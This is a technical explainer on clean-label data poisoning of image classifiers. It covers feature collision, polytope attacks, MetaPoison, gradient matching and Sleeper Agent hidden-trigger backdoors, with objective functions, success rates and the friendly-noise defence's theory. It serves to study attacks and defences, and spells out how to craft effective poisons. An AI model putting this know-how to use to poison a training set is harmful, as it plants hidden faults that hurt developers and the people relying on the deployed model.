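# Clean-label poisons, the sharp high-loss regions they create, and noise-based training defences

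## Clean-label poisoning: what the attacker changes and what the trained model does

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters some of the examples that someone else will use to train a machine-learning model. This gives the trained model a fault of the attacker's choosing without the attacker ever touching the finished model. A clean-label poison is a training example whose input has been slightly altered but whose label still looks correct, such as a photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", with its pixel values shifted by amounts that most people would not notice. Developers who gather images from the web are at risk because they rarely check each file by hand and the attacker does not need to control the labelling. As Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, an attacker can leave poisoned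 images online and wait for a data-collecting bot to pick them up.

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) offers an explanation of why such poisons work and a defence against them. On this account, poisons create small regions where the training loss is high and changes abruptly. As training lowers the loss in those regions, the model learns the attack. Adding suitable noise to every training image flattens the regions. Almost all the evidence for the explanation and the defence comes from small image classifiers, and most of it from one dataset, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and dog.

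### Training, and the loss at an example

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights and written $\theta$. Given an image $x$, it returns a probability for each class. The loss, $L(x, y, \theta)$, measures how badly the current weights do on image $x$ with label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

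The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the other way, over and over:

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i, \theta^k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of training examples. In practice, each step uses a random batch, often of 128 images, and a full pass through the data is called an epoch. Each image in a batch adds its own gradient to the sum, so an attacker can change how an image affects the weights by altering its pixels and leaving its label the same.

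The loss depends on the image and on the weights, so "sharp" can mean two different things. Input-space sharpness is how fast the loss changes when the image moves slightly and the weights stay fixed. Weight-space sharpness is how fast the loss changes when the weights move slightly and the data stay fixed. One common way to put numbers on them is to take the worst rise in loss within a small radius:

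$$S_{\text{input}}(x_i) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \rho} L(x_i + \delta, y_i, \theta) - L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

$$S_{\text{weight}}(\theta) = \max_{\|v\|_2 \le r} \bar{L}(\theta + v) - \bar{L}(\theta)$$

In these formulas, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|v\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change in the weights, and $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over the training set. Liu and colleagues plot the loss around a single poisoned image by changing the pixel values and keeping the weights fixed, so their plot shows input-space sharpness.

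### What each side can do and know

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe and can modify only a small part of the training set. A human reviewer glances at the modified images and labels them correctly. The operator trains the system, checks it on held-out images, and puts it into service. It works normally on other luggage but passes the target bag as safe.

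The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each image in a small subset and keeps every pixel change within a perturbation budget $\xi$, so that $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \xi$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budgets are 8 and 16, roughly 3% and 6% of the range. Liu and colleagues let the attacker alter 1% of the training images (500 on CIFAR-10), mostly with a budget of 16. The attacker cannot change labels or interfere with training. They usually know the victim's network architecture, but not its random starting weights, the batch order, or the random crops and flips that developers routinely apply to training images.

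The attacker wants to lower a second loss, the adversarial loss $L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta)$, which is the loss at a target image $x_t$ with the attacker's wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. This would be easy if the attacker could add the mislabelled target to the training set, since a deep network can fit almost any example. Under the clean-label rules, training has to lower the adversarial loss without using the target. The attacker therefore chooses perturbations to correctly labelled images so that training on them substitutes for training on the mislabelled target.

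The defender knows less than the attacker. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for cleaning poisoned data, assumes that the defender has the possibly poisoned dataset and a small set of examples that an expert has already checked. The defender does not know how many examples are poisoned, what the target or its intended label is, how large the budget was, or which attack produced the poisons. A defence that works without this information, such as noise, has to treat every image alike.

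Two experiments that both poison 1% of the training data are not necessarily comparable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and attack success changed with no consistent trend. One percent is also a large share of a web-scale dataset. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million image-text pairs, by buying expired web domains that the dataset indexes.

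### Why looking at the images does not help much

Some attacks published as clean-label change images too visibly to qualify. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one early method, run without a hard limit on pixel changes, made a cat image unrecognisable, and that another, with a limit of 25.5, covered an aeroplane image in obvious noise. They therefore set the limit at 8 in their own benchmark.

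People are bad at spotting poisons when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. Han and colleagues write that professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image but not its label. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment behind that number. The researchers built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each of 16 attacks, and poisoned 100 images in each set. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each expert one set, so that three experts checked every set. The experts saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

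The experts missed 8.33% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only labels, 10.8% when the attacker had changed both labels and pixels, and more than 86% on average when the attacker had changed only pixels. Zeng and colleagues put the miss rate of random guessing at around 90%, since a tenth of the images were poisoned, so the experts did little better than chance on the pixel-only poisons.

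The 86% figure averages only five of the 16 attacks, all of them backdoors, and so covers 15 of the 48 inspectors. The five do not include gradient matching or Sleeper Agent, the two attacks that matter most for the noise defence, so the figure does not give a detection rate for either. The study also used a single dataset of very small images, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how image resolution affects the result. The result is still good evidence against relying on inspection for images of this kind.

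### One chosen image, or any image with a trigger

In a targeted attack, also called a triggerless attack, the attacker tries to make the model assign a chosen wrong label to one specific, unaltered test image. In an example from Geiping and colleagues, the attacker perturbs correctly labelled training photographs of labrador retrievers. A model trained on the resulting dataset then classifies one particular unaltered photograph of an otter, which was not in the training set, as a dog.

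Such an attack can depend heavily on the exact target image. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision, the method from *Poison Frogs!*, which gives a poison nearly the same internal representation as the target. It succeeded in 92% of trials in a setting close to the original one, but in only 7% once they flipped the target image left to right. The attack may therefore fail if the attacker cannot predict the exact image that will reach the deployed system.

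In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, typically a small coloured patch, and the trained model misclassifies images that carry it. The attacker need not know these images in advance but must be able to put the patch on them at test time. Older backdoor attacks pasted the trigger onto training images and changed their labels, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls dirty-label. A reviewer can spot either the patch or the wrong label. The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) have correct labels and do not contain the trigger, which stays secret until the attacker uses it.

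*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with dogs and cats. The attacker slightly perturbs some training photographs of cats, but does not add the patch to any training image. The trained model recognises ordinary dogs as dogs, but labels a dog a cat when the attacker adds the patch to its photograph. The attack is built for one source class, here dogs, and the researchers measure its success only on patched images from that class.

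### Training from scratch, or only the last layer

How easily poisoning works depends heavily on how much of the network the victim trains. When the victim trains from scratch, all weights start at random values and the poisoned data affect all of them. In transfer learning, as most poisoning tests define it, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes it as a feature extractor that turns each image into a list of numbers, and trains only a new last layer.

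Clean-label poisoning is much easier when the model's features are frozen. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a dog-versus-fish classifier in which only the last layer was trained. They altered a dog photograph so that its features nearly matched those of a chosen fish photograph, then added that one image to the training set. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit the poison exactly. Doing so rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, so the model also classified the nearby target as a dog.

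When Shafahi and colleagues trained all layers of a different network, starting from pretrained weights, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poison's features were again among those of its own class and no longer close to the target's. In this setting, the attack needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

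Training from random weights is harder still for the attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting, and *Witches' Brew* used gradient matching to do so with far less computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark shows the gap in difficulty on CIFAR-10, with 1% of images poisoned and a perturbation budget of 8. Bullseye Polytope, in the table below, is a targeted attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

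| Attack | Last layer only, attacker has the extractor | Last layer only, attacker lacks the extractor | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

Transfer results also vary with the data. In this benchmark, the extractor was pretrained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues used the same data to pretrain the extractor and to train the last layer. They acknowledge that this is not true transfer learning but treat it as a worst case for the defender. In their tests without a defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time.

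### Poison success and ordinary accuracy

Two numbers describe the outcome of nearly every experiment in this field. Ordinary test accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The poison success rate, which Liu and colleagues call "poison accuracy", depends on the kind of attack. For a targeted attack it is the share of attacked training runs in which the target receives the attacker's label. For a backdoor it is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In notation close to that of Abbasi and colleagues, with $f_\theta(x)$ for the predicted class and $T(x)$ for the image with the trigger added:

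$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{backdoor success} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{adv}}\big]$$

The targeted success rate is much coarser than the backdoor rate because each training run yields only one success or failure. Liu and colleagues tested gradient matching on 20 poisoned datasets, so each success adds five percentage points. Their undefended rate of 75% means 15 successes. A defended rate of 0% means no successes in 20 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Their main backdoor test used 24 poisoned datasets, with 1,000 triggered images for each.

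An operator cannot detect an attack from accuracy alone. When Souri and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, accuracy fell only from 92.31% to 92.16%, but the backdoor worked on 85.27% of patched images from the source class.

Poison success alone is an equally poor guide to how good a defence is, because a model that has learned very little has not learned the attack either. Liu and colleagues compared several existing defences against Sleeper Agent. Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and masks it with noise, cut backdoor success from 83.48% to 13.14% but also cut test accuracy from 91.56% to 70.00%. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model not to respond to it, kept accuracy at 92.26% but left backdoor success at 85.11%. Spectral Signatures, which discards images with unusual internal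 features, fell between the two, with 37.17% backdoor success and 89.94% accuracy.

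## How a small change to an image is made to imitate another image's gradient

An attacker who poisons a training set has to solve one optimisation problem nested inside another. The victim picks weights that give a low training loss on the data they have gathered. The attacker has to pick perturbations so that those same weights also give a low adversarial loss on the target. If the attacker controls the first $P$ of the $N$ training images, the problem, as Geiping and colleagues set it out, is

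$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i, \theta)$$

with $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \xi$ for the $P$ poisoned images and $\delta_i = 0$ for the rest. The attacker's goal is on the left and the victim's ordinary training is on the right.

### Why attackers do not solve the problem exactly

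To improve a perturbation, the attacker needs to know how a small change to one pixel would alter the final weights. For linear classifiers and other simple models, training has a single best solution, and researchers have calculated this effect directly. For a deep network, the attacker would have to trace the change through every update of the training run, and numerical error grows with each one. *MetaPoison* puts the number of updates at roughly 100,000 for its own CIFAR-10 experiments. Muñoz-González and colleagues had earlier traced between 60 and 200. Their attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks, and they concluded that neural networks were more resistant to poisoning than other learning methods.

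Even an exact solution would be of limited use, because it would fit only one training run. A deep network has many sets of weights with low training loss, and the random starting point and batch order affect which one it reaches. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats this uncertainty as the main obstacle for poisoning attacks. The attacker needs perturbations that work across many runs, so practical attacks replace the exact problem with one that takes less computation and depends less on a single set of weights.

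### Surrounding the target in feature space

Feature collision leaves the training run out of the calculation altogether. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the network passes to its last layer for image $x$. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $x_b$ in the class that they want the target to receive, and look for a poison $x_p$ that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

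The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image, so that a person still gives it the base image's label. The constant $\beta$ balances the two terms. As in the dog-versus-fish test, a decision boundary that moves to include the poison in the base class then includes the target too.

Feature collision works poorly if the victim's feature extractor differs from the attacker's, since two images that collide in one feature space may be far apart in another. One remedy is to use several poisons. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes perturbed frog images that surround a target aeroplane image in feature space.

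Convex Polytope, the attack introduced in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), relies on a property of linear classifiers. Suppose the last layer scores features by $w \cdot \phi + b$ and gives all $k$ poisons a positive score. Then for any coefficients $c_j \ge 0$ that add up to 1,

$$w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \phi(x_j + \delta_j) + b \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \big(w \cdot \phi(x_j + \delta_j) + b\big) \;>\; 0$$

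Every point inside the shape spanned by the poisons therefore gets the same label as the poisons, so the attacker only has to get the target inside it. But nothing in Convex Polytope moves the target further in once it has crossed the edge, so the target tends to stay near the edge, where a slightly different extractor can put it outside again.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, place the target at the centre by setting every coefficient to $1/k$:

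$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are substitute extractors that the attacker trains because the victim's weights are unknown. The division stops an extractor with large feature values from dominating the sum. Fixing the coefficients also removes the slowest part of the calculation. When only the last layer was trained, making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. To check that centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other fixed sets of coefficients. Poisons made with more even coefficients generally succeeded more often, especially when the victim used an unfamiliar architecture.

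The same averaging makes the attack less dependent on one exact photograph. When Aghakhani and colleagues targeted the average features of five views of a car instead of one, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of views they had not used, an improvement of over 16%. This partly addresses Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that flipping the target image could defeat feature collision.

All these attacks assume that the attacker can approximate the victim's feature space before the victim trains. This assumption holds best when the victim freezes a known extractor. It is weaker when the attacker's substitute models were trained on different images from the victim's extractor. In that case, the success rate of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, even though the victim still trained only the last layer. If the victim fine-tunes every layer, the features change during training. Convex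 Polytope succeeded less than 5% of the time in that setting until its designers applied it to several layers at once. Bullseye Polytope also uses several layers.

When a victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no existing feature space to target. The victim's feature extractor may turn out very different from the attacker's, and the poisons are part of the data that trains it. *MetaPoison* reports that feature collision never succeeded in its tests on networks trained from scratch, regardless of the number of poisons.

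### Looking two training steps ahead

*MetaPoison* keeps the nested problem but shortens the training run inside it. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the attacker simulates two updates on data that include the poisons, then asks how the perturbations should change to lower the adversarial loss after the second update. Writing $\bar{L}(\theta; \delta)$ for the average training loss on the poisoned data,

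$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta_0; \delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta_1; \delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size for the perturbations. Two updates say little about a whole training run, and perturbations fitted to one network at one moment did not carry over to others. The researchers therefore averaged the adversarial loss over 24 networks at different stages of training and restarted each network from new random weights once it had trained for long enough.

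The resulting poisons do not collide with the target in feature space. When the researchers plotted the features of a fine-tuned network, the poisons were not even among the images of the target's class. Training on them still moved the target across the decision boundary, and with fine-tuning the attack reached 100% success using about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. For attacks on networks trained from scratch, the researchers allowed a slight colour shift on top of the usual pixel limit.

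The drawback is the amount of computation, which Geiping and colleagues put at the equivalent of almost 9,000 passes through the training data. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

In gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues perturb images that really belong to class $y_{\text{adv}}$ so that their gradients add up to something similar to $\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta)$, the gradient that training on the mislabelled target would add to each update. This avoids simulating any updates.

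The last layer shows how an image with a correct label can do this. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's weight matrix $W$ is

$$\nabla_W L(x, y, \theta) = \big(p(x) - e_y\big)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 in the place of the label and 0 elsewhere. The mislabelled target and the poison have the same label, so $e_y$ is the same for both. The attacker can change the other two quantities, $p(x)$ and $\phi(x)$, by changing the poison's pixels. If the poison had exactly the target's features, the predictions would agree as well and the two gradients would be identical. Feature collision therefore matches the gradient in the last layer, which is all that matters when the victim trains nothing else. A victim who trains from scratch updates every layer, and gradient matching covers them all.

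Ideally the two gradients would agree in size and direction at every set of weights the victim passes through. That is out of reach, partly because gradients vary greatly in size over a training run. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, and only at the weights $\theta$ of one network already trained on clean data. They minimise

$$B(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i, \theta)\Big\rangle}{\Big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta)\Big\| \; \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i, \theta)\Big\|}$$

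The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match, so individual ones may match badly. Liu and colleagues argue that the matching also raises the loss of the poisoned images, and they base their explanation of the attack on this claim.

Alignment matters because of what it does to the victim's updates. Write $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss and $\gamma$ for the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the whole training loss $\bar{L}$. Let $\Lambda$ limit how fast the adversarial gradient can change as the weights move. One update with step size $\alpha$ then satisfies

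$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1}) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k) - \alpha\, \|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla \bar{L}\| \cos\gamma + \alpha^2 \Lambda\, \|\nabla \bar{L}\|^2$$

When the victim takes a training step to lower their own loss, the adversarial loss is certain to fall too if $\cos\gamma$ is positive and the step is small enough that $\alpha\Lambda < \cos\gamma\, \|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\| / \|\nabla \bar{L}\|$.

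Geiping and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. It requires positive alignment at nearly every update, but the attacker arranges alignment at only one set of weights. The alignment also depends on the gradient of all the training data, of which the poisons are only about 1%. The researchers therefore measured the alignment while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. With clean data, it was positive early on and then turned negative, so ordinary training was working against the attacker. With poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout. The poisons seem to need only enough influence to keep the alignment positive, but this was observed in trained networks and the proof does not guarantee it.

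With no limit on pixel changes, the attacker could guarantee alignment at all weights by turning a poison into a copy of the target, which would have the same gradient as the mislabelled target. A small perturbation budget rules this out, so the attacker has only an approximation, which may not carry over to other weights.

Gradient matching is less reliable when the victim randomly crops and flips the training images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in every run without these changes, but in only 32.5% of runs with them. Success rose to 91.25% when the attacker also optimised the perturbations over randomly cropped and flipped copies.

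The method is also fast enough for larger datasets. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four hours of GPU time. Changing 0.05% of the images, with a perturbation budget of 8, worked 80% of the time against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The attack was less successful against Google's commercial Cloud AutoML service, whose design they did not know. With a perturbation budget of 32, the target received the attacker's label in one run out of five.

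### From one target to a hidden trigger

In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker does not know which image will need the wrong label. Sleeper Agent handles this by changing the adversarial loss. Souri and colleagues replace the single target with images from the source class $s$, such as dogs, and add the trigger patch $T$ to each:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\big[L(T(x), y_{\text{adv}}, \theta)\big]$$

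The attacker estimates this average from training images of the source class, then uses the same cosine rule to match the altered images' gradients to the average's gradient. The patch appears only in this calculation, which makes the gradients of the altered cats resemble those of patched dogs labelled "cat".

Gradient matching alone gave a fairly weak backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of images poisoned and a budget of 16, it worked on 33.95% of patched test images. Souri and colleagues made two additions. The first was to perturb the images with the largest training gradients, which raised the success rate to 63.49%. These images can have more influence on the weights because the size of an update depends on the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores.

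They also retrained the attacker's own network several times while making the poisons, because perturbations designed around a cleanly trained network can overfit to it, and the victim's network will have been trained on poisoned data. Retraining without image selection gave a success rate of 59.42%, and using both gave the full attack's 85.27%. On ImageNet, retraining raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

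Results varied widely around these averages, with some pairs of classes far easier to attack than others. Souri and colleagues suggest that a large object can dominate an image even with the patch on it. The poisons do not all have to come from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$. When the researchers perturbed images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the backdoor worked on 41.90% of patched images.

### Undefended success when the victim trains from scratch

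He et al. compared these attacks while testing their own variant, which accounts for small shifts in the victim's weights. The table gives their 2023 results for the existing attacks on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 trained from scratch, 1% of images poisoned and no dedicated defence.

| Attack | Budget 16 | Budget 8 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.7% | 1% | 0% |
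| *MetaPoison* | 42.5% | 28.1% | 5.2% |
| Gradient matching | 72.9% | 35.4% | 10.3% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | 3.5% | 1.3% | not reported |
| Sleeper Agent | 90.9% | 31.5% | not reported |

The first four rows are targeted attacks and the last two are backdoors. The attacks that rely on a fixed feature space almost never work here, including Saha and colleagues' backdoor, which uses a form of feature collision. The attacks that account for how training changes the weights do work, but they depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Halving it from 16 to 8 cut the success of gradient matching by about half and that of Sleeper Agent by about two thirds.

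Part of this comparison may not be independent evidence. The budget-16 figures for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope, *MetaPoison* and Saha and colleagues' backdoor match, to within rounding, figures in the earlier papers on gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, so He and colleagues may have taken some of them from those papers. The rate for gradient matching is clearly their own, and is lower than the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported. They attribute the difference to training for 160 epochs instead of 40, and in their tests the longer schedule did give lower success.

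The weak results for feature-space attacks also don't hold for every network and dataset. Geiping and colleagues tested the feature-collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives within their own procedure. On ResNet-18 with a budget of 16, the success rate was 1.25% for feature collision, 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 90% for gradient matching. On a six-layer network with a budget of 32, the rates were 52.5%, 78.75% and 86.25%, respectively. Aghakhani and colleagues point to another exception in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and beat gradient matching by 12 percentage points.

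The dataset also affects which of the stronger attacks does best. Sleeper Agent did better than gradient matching on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, He and colleagues measured 90.2% for gradient matching and 58.3% for Sleeper Agent at a budget of 16.

Nearly all the high success rates come from tests in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Souri and colleagues' poisons succeeded against VGG11 75.15% of the time when made on VGG11, but only 31.96% of the time when made on ResNet-18. Making poisons on several architectures at once can recover some of the loss, and a mixture that left out VGG11 reached 55.28% on it. The paper by He and colleagues gives two very different Sleeper Agent results for VGG11, 85.8% in its main comparison and 31.9% in a test of changed architectures. It says that all the poisons were made on ResNet-18, but the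 higher figure probably comes from poisons made on VGG11.

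## The local regions of high loss and how training fits them

Gradient matching and Sleeper Agent succeed because slightly altered images push the weights in the direction that a mislabelled target would. Liu and colleagues argue that a barely visible change can greatly alter an image's gradient only where the loss changes abruptly, and that an image moved into such a region has a high training loss.

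### From a matched gradient to a high loss

For a single poison to stand in for the mislabelled target, the attacker needs

$$\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i, \theta) \approx \nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \xi$$

An ordinary photograph of a dog has a gradient that makes the model slightly better at recognising dogs, which has little to do with calling one particular otter a dog. The perturbation therefore has to change the gradient a lot while changing the pixels very little. Suppose that, around image $x_i$, the gradient changes by at most $M$ for each unit of change in the pixels. Then

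$$\big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i, \theta)\big\| \le M\,\|\delta_i\|$$

If $M$ is small, no perturbation within the budget can bring the gradient close to the target's, so the attacker needs images around which $M$ is large.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the matching loss, which is the cosine objective of gradient matching applied to one image, as the perturbation varies. They find valleys where this loss is low, but not around every image. A poison is effective if its perturbation matches the attacker's gradient closely enough to drive the attack. In their account, each effective poison raises the training loss locally, and together these poisons form a sharp region of high loss. Training lowers the average loss, which includes the poisons' loss, and because the gradients are aligned, the same updates lower the adversarial loss.

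The argument has two gaps. First, only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match, so an attack could in principle succeed even if many of the individual gradients match poorly. Second, the inequality is about how fast the gradient changes, and a gradient can change quickly where the loss is low, so the claim that effective poisons have a high loss needs separate support.

That support is easiest to find when the victim trains only the last layer. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes the model in this case as learning to classify poisons near the target correctly. If a poison had exactly the target's features and the attacker's label, its training loss would equal the adversarial loss, which is high before the attack takes effect. This reasoning does not apply to training from scratch, where the features change.

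### Whether the sharp regions exist before the attack

In the first version of the friendly-noise paper, from August 2022, Liu and colleagues write that poisons "fall in" sharp regions that already exist. In later versions, they write that poisons "introduce" these regions. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

If poisons fall into existing regions, a network trained only on clean data should already have sharp regions near some images. An attacker could look for those images in advance, and the images should make better poisons than ones around which the loss is smooth. A network with a smoother loss should have fewer places where an attacker can put poisons.

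If poisons create the high-loss regions, a network trained on poisoned data should have sharper loss around the poisoned images than one trained on the same images without the perturbations. Sharpness measured on the clean network would then poorly predict which images make good poisons.

If the weights are held fixed, poisons cannot literally "introduce" sharp high-loss regions in input space, because the network already assigns a loss to every possible arrangement of pixels. A perturbation only moves an image from one arrangement to another. Poisons can still change the average training loss, because different images now contribute to it, and the weights that training arrives at.

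The later text keeps parts of the older account. Liu and colleagues still conclude that attacks "exploit sharp regions of the loss", and they describe friendly noise as moving images further from those regions. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, also describe sharp regions around a base image that an attacker can move the image into. The older wording fits the crafting stage better, since the attacker usually works with a network that has not been trained on any poisons.

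### A worked example with three classes

An example with invented numbers shows when a matched gradient requires a high loss. It uses the last layer of a three-class network, where the gradient is the residual $p(x) - e_y$ (the predicted probabilities minus the label) times the features. The cosine between two gradients is the cosine between their residuals times the cosine between their features, so the residuals can be compared separately.

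The network classifies the target as class 2, but the attacker wants it classified as class 1. With the attacker's label, the target's residual is $(0.02, 0.95, 0.03) - (1, 0, 0) = (-0.98, 0.95, 0.03)$. The other three images in the table actually belong to class 1.

| Image, with label 1 | Predicted probabilities | Loss | Cosine with target's residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
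| Mislabelled target | (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | 3.91 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Clean image | (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| High-loss poison | (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) | 0.51 | almost 1 | 0.55 |
| Low-loss poison | (0.97, 0.029, 0.001) | 0.03 | almost 1 | 0.04 |

The clean image's residual already has a cosine of 0.77 with the target's because both push the score for class 1 up, but the clean image's residual lacks a strong push against class 2. The high-loss poison adds that push because the network partly classifies it as class 2. The low-loss poison has the same loss as the clean image, but it also adds the push because nearly all of its small remaining error falls on class 2.

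Alignment alone therefore does not require a high loss. The low-loss poison's residual is about 13 times shorter than the high-loss poison's, though, so with features of equal length it has about a thirteenth of the effect on the weights. This holds in general. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, and $p_y = e^{-L}$ for cross-entropy loss. It follows that

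$$\big\|(p(x)-e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top\big\| \le \sqrt{2}\,\big(1-e^{-L}\big)\,\|\phi(x)\|$$

An image with near-zero loss can have a large gradient in the last layer only if its features are very large. In earlier layers, the gradient is the same residual multiplied by how strongly each weight affects the outputs, so a low-loss poison could have a large gradient there only if the outputs were unusually sensitive to the weights at that image.

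The effect on the target can be worked out as well. Let $z(x_t)$ be the scores that the last layer gives the target before turning them into probabilities. One update on a poison $x_p$ changes them by

$$\Delta z(x_t) = -\alpha\,\big(p(x_p)-e_1\big)\,\big(\phi(x_p)^\top \phi(x_t)\big)$$

The change is large if the poison has a large residual and its features overlap with the target's. If the step size times the overlap equals 1, one update on the high-loss poison raises the target's class 1 score by 0.40 and lowers its class 2 score by 0.38. The gap between the two scores starts at 3.86, so if the poison's residual stayed the same, the target would change class after five such updates, compared with 66 updates on the low-loss poison.

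In real training, the poison's residual shrinks as the model fits it, and clean images of the target's own class counteract its influence. The attacker can respond by adding more poisons, since 13 low-loss poisons influence the model about as much as one high-loss poison. The defensible claim is that a poison with much individual influence usually needs a raised loss. This is consistent with Souri and colleagues' finding that Sleeper Agent worked far better when they perturbed images that already had large gradients. Their finding also suggests that some of the loss may come from the choice of image rather than the perturbation.

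### What the loss plots can show

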